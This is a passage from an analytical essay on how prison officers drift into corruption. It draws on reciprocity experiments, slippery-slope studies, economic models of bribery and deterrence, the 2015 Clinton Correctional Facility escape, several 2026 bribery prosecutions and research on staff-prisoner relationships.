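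McCarthy traces the opportunity for corruption to officers' discretion. He finds a major incentive in defects of the prison's control structure, and his examples match those of Sykes: friendships with inmates, reciprocal relationships, and staff who rely on inmates to do their work for them. A prison can try to repair these defects, but it can't remove the opportunity without also removing the judgement that makes an officer useful. A guard who owes somebody a favour can easily return it through nonfeasance, which means failing to act when he should. He doesn't have to carry anything or meet anyone, and his inaction looks just like his everyday leniency.

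Hamilton's boundary seesaw model, published in 2010, describes how far such leniency has gone. Care and control sit on either side of the pivot, and an officer should stay near the middle. Hamilton calls a small movement a boundary shift, as when an officer relaxes a rule for one prisoner or starts calling him by his nickname. In a boundary crossing, the officer singles out a prisoner for special attention, kind or harsh. Boundary violations, at the ends of the seesaw, include inappropriate relationships, trafficking, breaches of security and abuse.

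The seesaw model is useful because it shows that guards can go wrong by being too harsh as well as too nice. An officer who hits a prisoner has moved too far towards control, and he too has a secret that the prisoner could reveal. But the model doesn't show where a shift becomes a crossing. Sharing food with a prisoner may be ordinary decency in one prison and a disciplinary offence in another. If an officer does it out of kindness, other prisoners may resent it, or the man who ate the food may threaten to report him. The image is also misleading because a seesaw comes level again when the weight moves back to the middle, but an officer who becomes strict again can't make a prisoner forget what he did last month.

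### From a favour to a threat

Suppose the prisoner in Harris's case is called Doyle, and their dealings began months before the parcel. One evening Doyle asks to finish a telephone call after the permitted time, and Harris lets him. Most officers would do the same, and most of them would be right to. Harris knows which rule he is bending and can see that no harm follows. He might get a mild reprimand if the governor found out, but refusing would lose him a little goodwill.

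Harris is unlikely to think of the telephone call as corruption. In *Exploring the path to corruption* (2023), a study of people who had acted corruptly, participants who had misapplied administrative procedures most often explained that they hadn't considered it corrupt. Some may have said this to excuse themselves, but Harris would have better grounds than most for saying it.

Then Doyle talks another man out of attacking Harris. Harris knows he has received something valuable, though nobody has asked for anything in return. He has done nothing wrong, and he could still report it to the governor. But he now relies on Doyle for protection, and he will think about losing it when Doyle next asks for something.

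The unopened parcel is a secret that could get Harris fired. Because he never looked inside, he can't tell how much trouble he is in. A governor might forgive him for birthday cards but would not for drugs. Only Doyle knows which it was, so he can judge the risk to Harris better than Harris can.

When Harris eventually refuses a request, the secret becomes leverage, which is power over someone that comes from knowing about a breach they want kept secret. In a simple version that Sykes described, if a guard who had let his authority slip tried to win it back, prisoners might threaten to send his superiors an anonymous note about his past negligence. Sykes thought this threat could sometimes be enough to keep things as they were. A guard who takes over a block from a lenient colleague has no such secret, but the prisoners there will still use ridicule and aggression to defend the arrangements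 they are used to.

Doyle gains more by threatening to expose Harris than by doing it, since he would lose a helpful officer and might prompt a search of his own cell. But Harris can't rely on this. Suppose he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Doyle will expose him and get him dismissed if he refuses to carry in the package Doyle now wants, and a 5 per cent chance that he will be caught if he carries it. Carrying it looks safer unless he considers a smuggling conviction more than ten times as bad as dismissal. But this calculation ignores the following month, when Doyle will be able to threaten him with exposure for smuggling, a much worse secret, as well as the first one.

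By this stage Harris either knows what he is carrying or is deliberately avoiding finding out, and he could go to prison. He could have reported himself after the parcel or, with less serious consequences, after the telephone call. But if his prison dismissed officers for every breach, however small, he would have had almost as much reason to hide the telephone call as the parcel, and Doyle could have started threatening him much earlier.

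Explicit blackmail may be uncommon, though, as it was in the studies of spies and of people who took Defense Department material. Those findings may not apply to prison officers, and coders can't record a threat that nobody has spoken. Harris could work out what Doyle might do without Doyle ever mentioning it.

### How a small gift creates an obligation

Economists have used controlled experiments to test how a gift creates an obligation. In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) ran experiments in Munich with 356 students, most of whom were not studying economics. In each round of the main experiment, one student, the decision maker, chose between two producers' products on behalf of another, the client. The products were simple lotteries, and the decision maker received a fixed wage of 20 tokens to choose in the client's interest. The producer whose product she chose earned 16 tokens,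 and the other producer earned nothing.

One producer could keep a token or give it to the decision maker, who would receive two tokens and couldn't refuse them. The producer chose before anyone saw the products, so the decision maker couldn't infer the product's quality from the gift. The students played 20 rounds anonymously with changing partners, and the producers never learned which product the decision maker had picked, so she had no reason to hope for another gift or fear revenge.

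When gifts were impossible, decision makers chose the potential giver's product 34.2 per cent of the time, which closely matched what the clients wanted. When the producer gave them a gift of two tokens, a tenth of their wage for the round, they chose it 67.9 per cent of the time. Even when the giver's product was so much worse that no sensible person could prefer it, almost half chose it after a gift, compared with under a tenth when gifts were impossible.

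Withholding the gift had a large effect too. When a producer could have given one but didn't, decision makers chose his product only 21.2 per cent of the time. Even when his product was the better one, they chose it only 55.6 per cent of the time, compared with 91.7 per cent when gifts were impossible. At these rates, a producer who kept his token would earn about 4.4 tokens in an average round, while one who gave it away would earn about 10.9. As these payoffs would suggest, producers usually gave the gift, doing so 71.5 per cent of the time.

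The decision makers knew why producers gave gifts, and on average they estimated accurately how often they had served their clients well, though they thought other decision makers were more easily swayed. They favoured the giver much less when buying for themselves, and not at all if the giver's product was much worse. People apparently find it easiest to return a favour when somebody else bears the loss. A guard who repays a prisoner by skipping a search is in that position, since the prison bears most of the risk.

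The results for withheld gifts suggest why officers find it hard to go back to the rules. On a wing where favours are normal, a prisoner may take an officer's refusal as an insult, even if the officer is only following the rulebook. The officer may also feel insulted if a prisoner stops passing on news.

Disclosing gifts and keeping them small did not solve the problem. Decision makers behaved much the same when clients could see everything, and a gift three times as large had less influence, with 50 per cent choosing the giver's product. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that people expect a gift more when it would benefit them more, and feel less grateful for a gift they expected. The published study was larger, with 740 students according to *You owe me*, Romagnoli's (2017) article for the American Economic Association. In that study, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) again concluded that disclosure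 and size limits may be ineffective.

A guard has far stronger reasons to resist than the students in the hour-long Munich laboratory experiment, where no rule forbade the gift and a bad choice cost another student a few tokens. But the experiment also left out any future meetings between giver and recipient, and a guard will see the same prisoner tomorrow. The obligation that Malmendier and Schmidt measured is therefore probably only part of what he feels.

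### A slippery slope or a cliff

An obligation to return a favour can stay small, but the slippery slope argument is that it often grows into something worse, because each small breach makes the next one easier. Experiments testing this have produced conflicting results.

*How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main studies, including one in which Welsh and colleagues (2015) gave people three rounds of a puzzle and raised the reward each time. The rate of lying rose gradually, as the slippery slope argument predicts. But the incentive to lie rose too, so we can't tell from the increase alone how much of it came from habit.

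Garrett and colleagues kept the reward the same in every round and paid for one round chosen at random, and the number of lies still increased. Effron and colleagues paid for all 20 rounds and saw no escalation until the end, when participants knew they had one last chance.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the payment method explained the difference. In their first study, 76 students who had mostly come for the money rolled a die on a computer 20 times. They wrote down the first throw of each round, and higher numbers paid more. The experimenters falsely told them that the computer couldn't store that throw, so they thought they could lie safely. Lying kept increasing among the 38 students whose pay depended on one random round, but it rose and then fell among the other 38, who received the total. Wu and colleagues forced both fitted curves to start from zero, which builds in some of the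 early rise, but a separate analysis confirmed that the two groups had different trends. In two more experiments in which students received the total, lying kept escalating when they were dissatisfied with their pay but not when they were satisfied, so people may stop once they feel they have had enough.

Köbis and colleagues (2017) argue that people can enter severe corruption abruptly rather than gradually. In four experiments, they gave some participants an immediate chance to act in a severely corrupt way, and others that chance only after minor corruption. Pacific Standard's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes the first experiment as a five-round auction game. Participants were more likely to commit the severe act when the chance came immediately. Köbis and colleagues kept the size of the payoffs constant, so it couldn't explain this difference. Participants' opinions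 of the acts couldn't explain it either.

Köbis suggested in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up* that people making decisions in quick succession may dislike being corrupt repeatedly and prefer to take the benefit all at once. This explanation makes sense, since one large act needs only one excuse. But it also limits how far the finding applies to guards, who usually have more time between decisions. Harris, for example, had a week between parcels in which to get used to what he had done or regret it.

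These results strongly suggest that severe corruption can begin without small steps. A guard with a clean record may accept the first large bribe he is offered, and a prison that looks only for gradual decline will miss him. The evidence that small breaches make people more willing to commit large ones is mixed at best.

But the escalation studies cover only what a breach does to the person who commits it, and leave out the leverage it can give someone else. A student who misreports a die alone in a room gives nobody a hold over him, and he can be honest in the next round and lose only the money. Harris's difficulty came largely from the hold his breach gave Doyle, and it would have been the same if he had felt just as guilty about the tenth parcel as about the first. The case for worrying about small favours therefore doesn't depend on whether guilt fades with repetition.

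Small favours still don't predict defection well, because nearly every honest officer has overlooked a minor breach, just as nearly every officer jailed for smuggling must have. Investigations into inappropriate relationships in England and Wales involve only a small fraction of officers each year. Even allowing for many undetected cases, that fraction would be far larger if tolerance usually led to defection. A favour becomes dangerous mainly when the officer wants to hide it and the prisoner knows this. An extended telephone call gives Doyle very little leverage if Harris would happily mention it to the governor.

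### The Clinton escape of 2015

In June 2015 two murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. More than 1,000 law enforcement officers searched for them for three weeks before killing Matt and capturing Sweat. The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, investigated the escape. Her office carried out more than 175 interviews, including some with Sweat, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*. In her 2016 report, as quoted by the television station WTSP, she blamed the "willful, criminal conduct" of Joyce Mitchell, a civilian employee who supervised prisoners in the tailor shop, and the "reckless actions of a veteran correction officer", Gene Palmer, who had been an officer for 27 years.

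Clinton had long used privileges to keep order, much as Sykes would have expected. Prisoners could cook outdoors in the North Yard, and the prison's historian told North Country Public Radio's *Inside Clinton Correctional* (2015) that the practice grew into "a way that [the guards] could control things". Matt and Sweat lived on an honour block, where well-behaved prisoners could cook their own meals. Years before his arrest, Palmer had also spoken openly about depending on prisoners. In a radio interview in 2000, he described a "rat system" of informing that staff used to suppress a lot of trouble (Keneally, *What New York Prison Guard Said About Life Behind Bars*, 2015).

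Palmer also traded favours with the prisoners. In his statement to investigators, summarised in ABC News' *Corrections Officer Gene Palmer Gave Prison Escapees Paint and Tools in Exchange*, he said he had bought paint for Sweat about two years before the escape, and had twice bought paint and brushes for Matt. In return, Matt gave him "elaborate paintings" and information about other prisoners' offences. Prosecutors said that Palmer also provided hand tools four times from November 2014. He let Sweat alter the wiring in a restricted area behind the cells, supposedly so that the men could cook better. The Inspector General found that he had made sure they had adjacent cells.

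At the end of May 2015 Palmer accepted a package of frozen meat from Mitchell, who had hidden tools in it, and took it to Matt the next day. Palmer said he hadn't known about the tools, Mitchell said the same, and Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break* (2016) also describes him as delivering them unknowingly. Palmer pleaded guilty to charges connected with the contraband and to official misconduct, and received six months in jail and a $5,000 fine.

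Palmer was in much the same position as Harris with the parcel. He didn't know what was inside the meat, but he knew he was carrying an unsearched package to a prisoner as a favour, and the district attorney said that even the food counted as contraband. He defected by the definition used here. His ignorance reduces his blame but also made him more useful to Matt, because an officer who knew about the tools might well have refused. After the escape he burned some of the paintings and buried others, so by then he understood how they would look.

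His statement, as ABC News reports it, mentions no threat. He described the access he gave Sweat as a favour to Matt. He had good reason to mention blackmail if there had been any, since it would have made him look more like a victim. Reciprocity and long familiarity could be enough to explain what he did, and the information he received would have helped him keep the block quiet.

Mitchell's favours also began small. She told Time that she first brought the men cookies and brownies, and that she worried someone would check her bag but nobody ever did. She told police, ABC7 News reported, that she phoned Matt's daughter for him and then got him things he couldn't get himself. JD Journal quotes her as saying that he told her at first that the tools were for making frames, but that she later learned the men had cut through a wall. She kept helping them and agreed to drive the getaway car, but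 on the night she panicked and stayed away. She pleaded guilty and received a sentence of two years and four months to seven years.

The main difference between Mitchell and Palmer is that Mitchell knew about the planned escape while she could still have prevented it. But by then she could hardly report it without revealing her own part. She stood to lose her job and her liberty, and probably also her marriage, because she had become romantically involved with both men. She told police she had enjoyed their attention and got "caught up in the fantasy". In the later interview, she said she had refused to bring tools until Matt threatened to hurt her husband, who also worked at the prison.

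Both explanations may be partly true. But the later one makes her look less culpable, and in the same interview she said the relationship had never gone beyond flirtation, which contradicts what she had told police about sexual contact with Matt. A threat of violence differs from a threat to reveal a secret, but one can reinforce the other, because a worker who has already smuggled something in can't easily ask her employer for protection.

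Neither case was entirely gradual or entirely sudden. Palmer traded favours for about two years, and he could see the package as one more favour. Mitchell moved faster. The Inspector General found that the plot began in January 2015, about five months before the escape, and that the men got Mitchell's help immediately. ABC7 News likewise reports that Matt began his relationship with her only after he had planned to escape, so he was preparing for the escape while she felt that a friendship was getting out of hand.

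Other officers missed several chances to stop them. Staff at the front gate were supposed to search employees' bags but didn't search Mitchell's. She gave officers baked goods to help her get past the metal detectors, according to a law enforcement official cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *Frozen meat*. The New York Times' *'Systemic' Lapses Found in Escape of 2 Killers From Dannemora Prison* reported that staff inspected cells 15 times in the months before the escape without finding the tools. In one inspection, on 21 March, they overlooked a hole about a foot and a half wide in the rear wall of Matt's cell. The cell measured only about 48 square feet, according to WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape*.

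The night counts were worse. Sweat spent 85 nights out of his cell, when officers should have made more than 400 checks. The Inspector General concluded that a single proper check would have exposed him. If officers had done just one check in every hundred properly, at random, Sweat's chance of getting through 400 of them would have been 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent, so proper checks must have been extremely rare on his block at night. Officers falsified records of rounds at the start of the night shift and did crosswords or read instead. One of them, Ronald Blair, told investigators, "We'd get lazy." Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape* reports that Matt and Sweat chose a night when Blair was on duty because he didn't make late checks.

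These officers apparently knew nothing of the plot, and nobody had given them paintings. They resembled Harris on the Wednesday when he was too tired to open the parcels he stamped. Any one of them could have prevented the escape by walking along a corridor and looking properly, so Palmer and Mitchell's help was enough only because so many others at Clinton had stopped checking.

Managers also had some warning. Mitchell had a reputation for being too friendly with prisoners, but her supervisor testified that staff shortages and production pressures left no choice but to put her in charge of the shop. By February 2015, officials were investigating her relationship with Sweat, but they failed to interview relevant witnesses. After the escape, some staff refused to cooperate with the Inspector General even with immunity from prosecution. BTPM (2018) reported that the Inspector General's office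 later found further lapses at Clinton and another improper relationship between a civilian worker and a prisoner.

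## Money, risk and the incentive to continue

Money played little part at Clinton, but many other guards defect for cash. Economists have a simple way to describe the guards' choice that helps explain why a guard who has taken one bribe often takes another.

### When a bribe is worth taking

In the basic model, a guard gains by defecting when

B > p × L

Here B is what the guard gains from the act, p is the chance that he is caught, and L is everything he would lose if caught, including his wages, his pension and perhaps his freedom. His expected loss, p × L, is the average loss across many guards who took the same risk.

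*Prison Staff Wrongdoing* (Frow-Jones, 2024), a doctoral study of two men's prisons in England and Wales, cites offers of up to £3,000, almost two months' pay, for smuggling in iPhones. Suppose a stranger offers Harris £3,000 to carry in a package. Harris has a clean record at this point and values what he could lose at £200,000. If he puts the chance of detection at 2 per cent, his expected loss is £4,000 and he should refuse. At 1 per cent it is £2,000, and he gains by accepting. The break-even chance is the bribe divided by the potential loss (B/L), or 1.5 per cent, and no officer can estimate his chances of detection that finely.

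### Why stopping can cost more than continuing

The sum changes once Harris has passed the unopened parcel, because he is then at risk whether or not he carries the package. He now has to compare two chances of exposure: c if he continues and s if he stops. Continuing pays when

B > (c − s) × L

For a guard with a clean record, s is zero and c equals p, which gives the first formula again. Suppose Harris sees a 40 per cent chance that the parcel will eventually be discovered, and that exposure for either breach would cost him £200,000. The package adds a 2 per cent risk, but only in the 60 per cent of cases where he would otherwise have been safe, so c is 41.2 per cent. Taking the package therefore adds 1.2 per cent of £200,000, or £2,400, to his expected loss. The £3,000 he should have refused with a clean record now more than covers that.

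The prisoner can also raise s. If Doyle has leverage over Harris and a refusal would raise the chance of exposure from 40 to 45 per cent, carrying the package becomes the safer choice, and Harris would do it without being paid.

Both results assume that Harris would lose no more for the second breach than for the first. Suppose instead that the parcel alone would lose him his job but not his liberty, a loss of £120,000, and that an investigation into either breach would uncover both. Even with Doyle's threat, the expected loss from stopping is 45 per cent of £120,000, or £54,000. The expected loss from continuing is 41.2 per cent of £200,000, or £82,400. Harris should now stop unless somebody offers him more than £28,400 to continue. Economists call this marginal deterrence, and the modern literature on it begins with Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. In the standard illustration,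 a kidnapper has more reason to spare his victim if murder would bring a heavier sentence. A prison service that punishes a first favour as severely as a year of smuggling loses this deterrent against continuing.

A far-sighted guard would set the price of a first breach high enough to cover the later ones. Staff whom Frow-Jones interviewed thought that people who planned to smuggle once seldom managed to stop after that. Bert, an interviewee with counter-corruption experience, said of officers under blackmail: "They can't stop, so either we catch them or they go off sick." Those who go sick, he added, eventually resign. The formula leaves out resignation, which is a fairly good way out for the guard because a prisoner gains little by threatening someone who can no longer smuggle. But Bert was describing other people's experience. The authorities refused Frow-Jones access to staff under investigation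 and to prisoners convicted of such offences, so she could not ask them whether they had wanted to stop.

### The price of silence

A guard can also sell his silence about something he has found. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this kind of bargain in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper that led to an influential article the following year. His model has a principal who wants information, a supervisor who can obtain it, and an agent whom the supervisor watches. In a prison, these would be the governor, the guard and the prisoner.

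Tirole's main example is a factory. An engineer checks a sample of a worker's pieces for faults and reports to a manager, who sees only that the pieces have arrived. If nobody can pay the engineer secretly, the manager can give him a fixed wage, so that he gains nothing by lying, and base the worker's pay on his reports. But if secret payments are possible, the worker will pay for a better report, because he loses money when the engineer reports faults. A fixed wage gives the engineer no reason to refuse. In Tirole's extreme case, the engineer becomes useless and the manager would do better not to hire him.

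The 1986 model allows a remedy, because there the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. The principal can reward him for producing evidence against the agent, and honesty pays when

R ≥ T

where R is the reward for an honest report and T is the most that the agent would pay for silence. Suppose Harris finds a phone in Doyle's cell, and that a report would cost Doyle £1,500 in all, counting the phone and his lost privileges. If the prison pays Harris £200 for each phone he reports, any bribe between £200 and £1,500 leaves both men better off. The prison has to pay £1,500 to close the gap. If secret payments are awkward, and a middleman would keep 40 per cent, Harris could receive at most £900 and a £900 reward would be enough.

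Harsher punishment for prisoners makes the problem worse. If the prison doubles what Doyle loses from a report, it also doubles what he will pay Harris to keep quiet, so the reward has to rise too. The prison also can't simply set a very generous reward. At £2,000 a phone, the two men could arrange for Harris to "find" one, cover Doyle's £1,500 loss and share the other £500. An officer who can plant a phone, which the model rules out, might also frame an innocent prisoner to earn the reward, or demand money from the prisoner not to.

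Harris's original favour was different again, because he agreed not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended Tirole's model to cover a supervisor who is paid to stop monitoring. Rewarding evidence helps less directly here, because a guard who never opens the parcel has no evidence to report or sell.

For convenience, Tirole treats secret payments as money, but he expects most of them to take other forms. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French state enterprises usually sided with their workers and told their superiors little. A guard who keeps quiet in return for an orderly block is making the same kind of bargain, and a governor would find it hard to offer him more than the prisoners do. She would have to know what an orderly block was worth to him, and she would be asking him to report the arrangement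 that makes her prison look well run. Tirole also argues that long relationships help such bargains last, which is part of the case for rotating staff.

### Wages high enough to be worth keeping

An employer can also raise L by making the job more valuable. Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) proposed paying enforcers more and monitoring them, so that they would do better by staying honest. Economists now use the term "efficiency wage" for above-market pay meant to improve conduct or effort.

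The size of the premium follows from the guard's choice. Suppose that dismissal is the only penalty and that a guard who loses his job also loses the bribe. If he stays honest, he keeps the premium for certain. If he takes the bribe, he has a chance of 1 − p of keeping both the premium and B, and a chance of p of keeping neither. Honesty is at least as good when

premium ≥ B × (1 − p) / p

If a guard is offered a £3,000 bribe and has a 2 per cent chance of being caught, the premium has to be £147,000. If better monitoring raises that chance to 10 per cent, £27,000 is enough. The employer can spread the premium over the rest of the guard's career, because dismissal would cost him all the remaining payments. Over 20 years, ignoring interest, the premium is £7,350 a year in the first case and £1,350 in the second. A guard about to retire has almost no future premium to lose, so the employer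 needs another deterrent, such as a pension that he would forfeit for corruption.

Becker and Stigler recognised that such wages could be expensive and suggested that employers recover the cost by charging recruits an entrance fee. That makes sense if many people want the job. In a 2023 parliamentary survey that Frow-Jones cites, however, over 40 per cent of officers in the main uniformed grades in England and Wales intended to leave within five years. Someone who already plans to leave loses little by being dismissed, so the threat of dismissal will hardly deter him unless prosecution follows.

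### Evidence from prisons

Peterson and Kim (2025), in *Staff as a conduit for contraband*, tested three common assumptions about why staff smuggle: inappropriate relationships with prisoners, a desire for money, and the opportunity created by weak oversight. They regarded the first two as mostly premeditated and the third as opportunistic. Earlier studies had mostly surveyed officers or former prisoners in a single prison system, but Peterson and Kim used data on 301 prisons in six US states. They examined whether measures of each explanation helped to account for the levels of drugs and mobile phones in a prison, after allowing for other differences between prisons, and found modest support for all three.

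The results for money and oversight fit the basic model, since money raises B and weak oversight lowers p. But the study compares prisons rather than officers. Drugs also arrive through visitors, the post and packages thrown over walls, and a prison that searches harder may record more contraband because it finds more. The results therefore can't show what proportion of corrupt officers acted for money.

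The best-known work linking pay to the behaviour of individual officers comes from Texas. In *The Economics of "Crossing Over"*, Worley and Worley (2016) concluded that poor pay, a belief that colleagues were breaking the rules and a lack of family support led some officers to take less pride in their work and grow closer to prisoners as a result. This supports paying officers better, but for a different reason from Becker and Stigler's. In Becker and Stigler's model a badly paid officer has little to lose, whereas Worley and Worley suggest that he feels deprived compared with other people and stops caring about the job. If Worley and Worley are right, a pay rise that still leaves officers feeling poorly treated may achieve less than Becker and Stigler's formula implies.

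In Frow-Jones's survey of officers, 60 per cent thought that corrupt colleagues acted mainly to make money, but only about a quarter thought that those colleagues had financial problems. One respondent gave the reasons as "Financial gain opportunity, low risk and low consequences", which closely matches the basic model. However, these are honest officers' guesses about dishonest ones, and greed is a convenient explanation for people who want to think they could never do the same.

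### Three bribery cases from 2026

One recent prosecution gives some idea of the sums involved. In September 2026 WSB-TV's *Former correctional officer took $80K to smuggle meth, phones into Georgia prison* reported that a former officer at a federal prison in Jesup, Georgia, had been sentenced to four years. She admitted taking more than $80,000 between May and September 2022, or about $16,000 a month, for bringing in drugs and phones. She pleaded guilty to 24 counts of accepting a bribe and 16 of money laundering. The investigation began after a report that prisoners were sending her money. Two prisoners received further sentences, both longer than hers.

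A court in Seoul punished a prison officer more harshly for taking a smaller sum. *조폭 수용자에 7000만원 받고…햄버거·불닭 건넨 교도관* (김, 2026), a Korean news report, describes how the officer befriended a prisoner with a gang background on the block he supervised. Over three years and seven months he accepted money, shoes, hotel stays and other benefits worth about 70 million won (around $50,000). In return he brought in hamburgers, hot sauce and clothes, and passed on another prisoner's personal details. In July 2026 the court sentenced him to seven years in prison, fined him 150 million won and ordered him to forfeit what he had received. The prisoner got two years, and a lawyer who helped deliver the bribes got one.

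The largest sum is still partly an allegation. Wood (2026), in *Former SCDC Officer Accused Of Taking $550K In Bribes To Smuggle Contraband*, reported in June that federal prosecutors had charged seven people over bribery at Lee Correctional Institution in South Carolina. Prosecutors allege that a corporal who had spent years in posts meant to keep contraband out took more than $550,000 between August 2018 and May 2023, or roughly $9,500 a month. She and four others had agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, but Wood reports no sentences. The other two, one of them a former prisoner, had only been charged and are presumed innocent.

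All three schemes went beyond a single lapse, but their length doesn't prove that there was less to lose by continuing than by starting. If a bribe is worth more than the expected loss in January, a similar bribe will probably be worth it in February too, even if the officer is free to stop. The Seoul judges found that the officer had actively demanded bribes, which suggests he wasn't looking for a way out. A long scheme doesn't require unusual skill either. At a constant 2 per cent monthly risk of detection, an officer would have nearly a one in three chance of lasting 58 months, about as long as the alleged scheme in South Carolina.

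The officer in Seoul received less than the officer in Georgia but will serve a longer sentence. The courts, laws and offences were all different, but the comparison shows that L can depend only loosely on the amount received. These cases can't show whether bribery usually pays.

### What the calculation leaves out

Many insiders do harm without being paid for it, as did most of the recent spies Herbig studied. One way to account for this is to count affection, revenge or safety as part of B. Frow-Jones describes a study by Loughran and colleagues that defends the rational-choice approach this way, with a wider list of both rewards and costs. But assuming a large enough reward can explain any act after the event, so the formula is informative only when somebody can estimate B without first knowing what the guard did.

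Guards also have to act on their own estimate of p. At one of the prisons Frow-Jones studied, 61 per cent of respondents disagreed that the risk of being caught was low, and at the other 48.7 per cent did. Guards who accept bribes will tend to be those who think the risk is low. So even if guards' estimates are right on average, those who defect will tend to have underestimated the risk, and raising the real risk may not deter them unless they notice.

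The bribe on offer can rise along with the risk of detection. According to Frow-Jones, an evaluation of a £100 million security programme in the prisons of England and Wales noted that where the new measures reduced trafficking, prisoners put more pressure on staff and staff could charge more. Suppose that tighter searches double Harris's chance of detection to 4 per cent. With a clean record, his expected loss rises from £4,000 to £8,000. If scarcity also pushes the offer from £3,000 to £9,000, he can now expect to gain by accepting, whereas before the tighter searches he could expect to lose. The prison may still be better off overall because fewer prisoners can pay £9,000, but the officers who remain corrupt will make more money.

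Frow-Jones argues that rational choice explains only part of prison corruption. Officers usually have time to think and some choice about what to do, but if fear of detection were the only obstacle, many more people would be corrupt, and most people obey the law because they think it right. She divides offenders into three types. Predatory offenders look for ways to make money from the start or soon after joining, and rational choice explains them best, although organised criminals have coerced some of them. Disillusioned offenders join honestly and become willing to consider a bribe only after the job has embittered them or a private problem has worn them down. Unintentional offenders cross a boundary through inexperience or personal difficulty and then feel unable to report themselves. They may weigh the risks quite carefully by the time a prisoner asks for something serious, but they didn't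 when they first crossed the boundary.

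## Personal attachment and problems kept secret

An officer who would refuse any bribe may still act against the prison to help a prisoner they have come to care about. The attachment may be a romance or only a friendship, and it often grows out of the officer's duties. Officers are supposed to talk to prisoners, calm them down and notice when they are in trouble, and an officer who does this well will get to know some of them.

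### How a working relationship becomes personal

Suppose Harris's marriage is breaking up and he has told nobody at work. Doyle has been on the wing for a year and probably spends more waking hours near Harris than Harris's wife does. One morning Doyle says Harris looks tired and asks if everything is all right at home. Nobody else has asked, so Harris tells him.

*Literature Review* (Goldsmith, Halsey and de Vel-Palumbo, 2018), written for Queensland's prison service, describes the disclosure of a personal crisis as a common tipping point in such relationships. The next day, Doyle can ask about the marriage, and Harris has somebody who remembers what he said and takes his side. *Sexual Boundary Violations Committed by Female Forensic Workers* (Faulkner and Regehr, 2011) warns that people who exchange personal problems become less sure that their relationship is professional, particularly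 when the prisoner does the comforting.

Harris would be embarrassed if a colleague overheard, so he starts talking to Doyle when nobody else is near. Neither man has said anything very compromising, but they now share something the prison doesn't know about. A few weeks later, Harris hears that officers are going to search Doyle's cell. He feels saying nothing would betray a friend, so he warns Doyle. Harris feels he owes something to both the prison and Doyle, whereas an officer who takes a bribe usually knows which side he ought to be on.

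Harris had several chances to tell his manager. On the first day, reporting the conversation would have meant an awkward ten minutes. After a month of private talks, he would also have had to explain why he hadn't mentioned them, and the manager would probably have moved one of the two men, leaving Harris without the only person he confided in. After the warning, he would have had to confess to serious misconduct and get Doyle into trouble as well. Faulkner and Regehr describe staff in this position who know they are breaking the rules but can't ask for guidance as their situation gets worse.

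The trade website Corrections1 lists warning signs for staff, including thinking about a prisoner while off duty, keeping secrets with him and swapping assignments to be near him. A colleague might notice the swaps, but only Harris knows what he thinks about at home. Spotting the earliest signs therefore depends on Harris being honest with himself when he doesn't much want to be.

### Transference

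*Professional Boundaries in Corrections* (Cooke, Hall and colleagues, 2019) compares officers with psychotherapists. In psychotherapy, transference means that a patient directs feelings and expectations from other relationships at the therapist, for example by treating her as the mother who never listened. Countertransference is the therapist's own emotional response to the patient. A therapist may come to believe that only she understands a patient, and mistake this for love.

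Cooke and colleagues think that similar feelings develop between officers and prisoners, and that some prisoners exploit them. They attribute Joyce Mitchell's part in the Clinton escape to romantic transference. But she was in the therapist's position in their comparison, so countertransference would be the closer term. Her testimony that the two prisoners "zoned in on my unhappiness" is consistent with either term.

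The comparison helps because therapists expect to have such feelings and learn to discuss them with a supervisor. An officer without this preparation may think his feelings are unique, or that admitting them would end his career. Cooke and colleagues add that officers have more physical contact with prisoners than psychiatrists usually have with patients, hold more power over them, and can't simply end the relationship. They also borrow a classification of psychiatrists who violate boundaries, which includes the "lovesick", who are filling a gap in their own lives, and people who take pride in their selfless devotion to their work. A manager looking for idle or cynical staff could easily miss an officer who takes pride in his devotion.

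But Cooke and colleagues illustrated transference in officers with three notorious cases described in official reports or court documents, and didn't measure it. Harris may also have befriended Doyle simply because he was lonely and Doyle was kind to him. Either way, staff would need somebody safe to talk to.

### What the Texas studies found

The best-known study of these relationships, *Fatal Attraction* (Marquart, Barnhill and Balshaw-Biddle, 2001), used the personnel files of 508 security staff whom the Texas prison system disciplined between 1995 and 1998 for personal relationships with prisoners or prisoners' families. The relationships typically developed over weeks or months, and most violations came in the employee's first 36 months of work.

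Marquart and his colleagues distinguished sexual contact from "dual relationships", in which an employee was also something else to the prisoner, such as a girlfriend or a friend. They then sorted the cases by what seemed to lie behind them. Faulkner and Regehr give the results:

| Apparent explanation | Dual relationships | Sexual contact |
|---|---|---|
| Lovesickness: the employee idealised the prisoner | 75% | 60% |
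| Predation: the employee exploited the prisoner | 7% | 36% |
| Naivety about the professional relationship | 16% | 2% |
| Rescue: the employee felt sorry for the prisoner | 1% | 2% |

Most of the lovesick employees were women, and they often imagined a life with the prisoner after his release. Some had written in letters about violence at home, an unhappy marriage or boredom. Most of the predators were men. However, the files came from disciplinary investigations, and an investigator who expected men to be predators and women to be romantics might have described the same conduct differently in a man and a woman. The study also covers only staff who were caught.

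Two later studies used interviews with prisoners. *Prison guard predators* (Worley, Marquart and Mullings, 2003) draws on interviews with 32 prisoners whom the authorities had investigated over relationships with staff. *Preventing Fatal Attractions* (Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen, 2010) also uses interviews with 32 prisoners, probably the same ones, to examine what the relationships had led to and how prisons might prevent them. If they were the same prisoners, the second study does not independently confirm the first.

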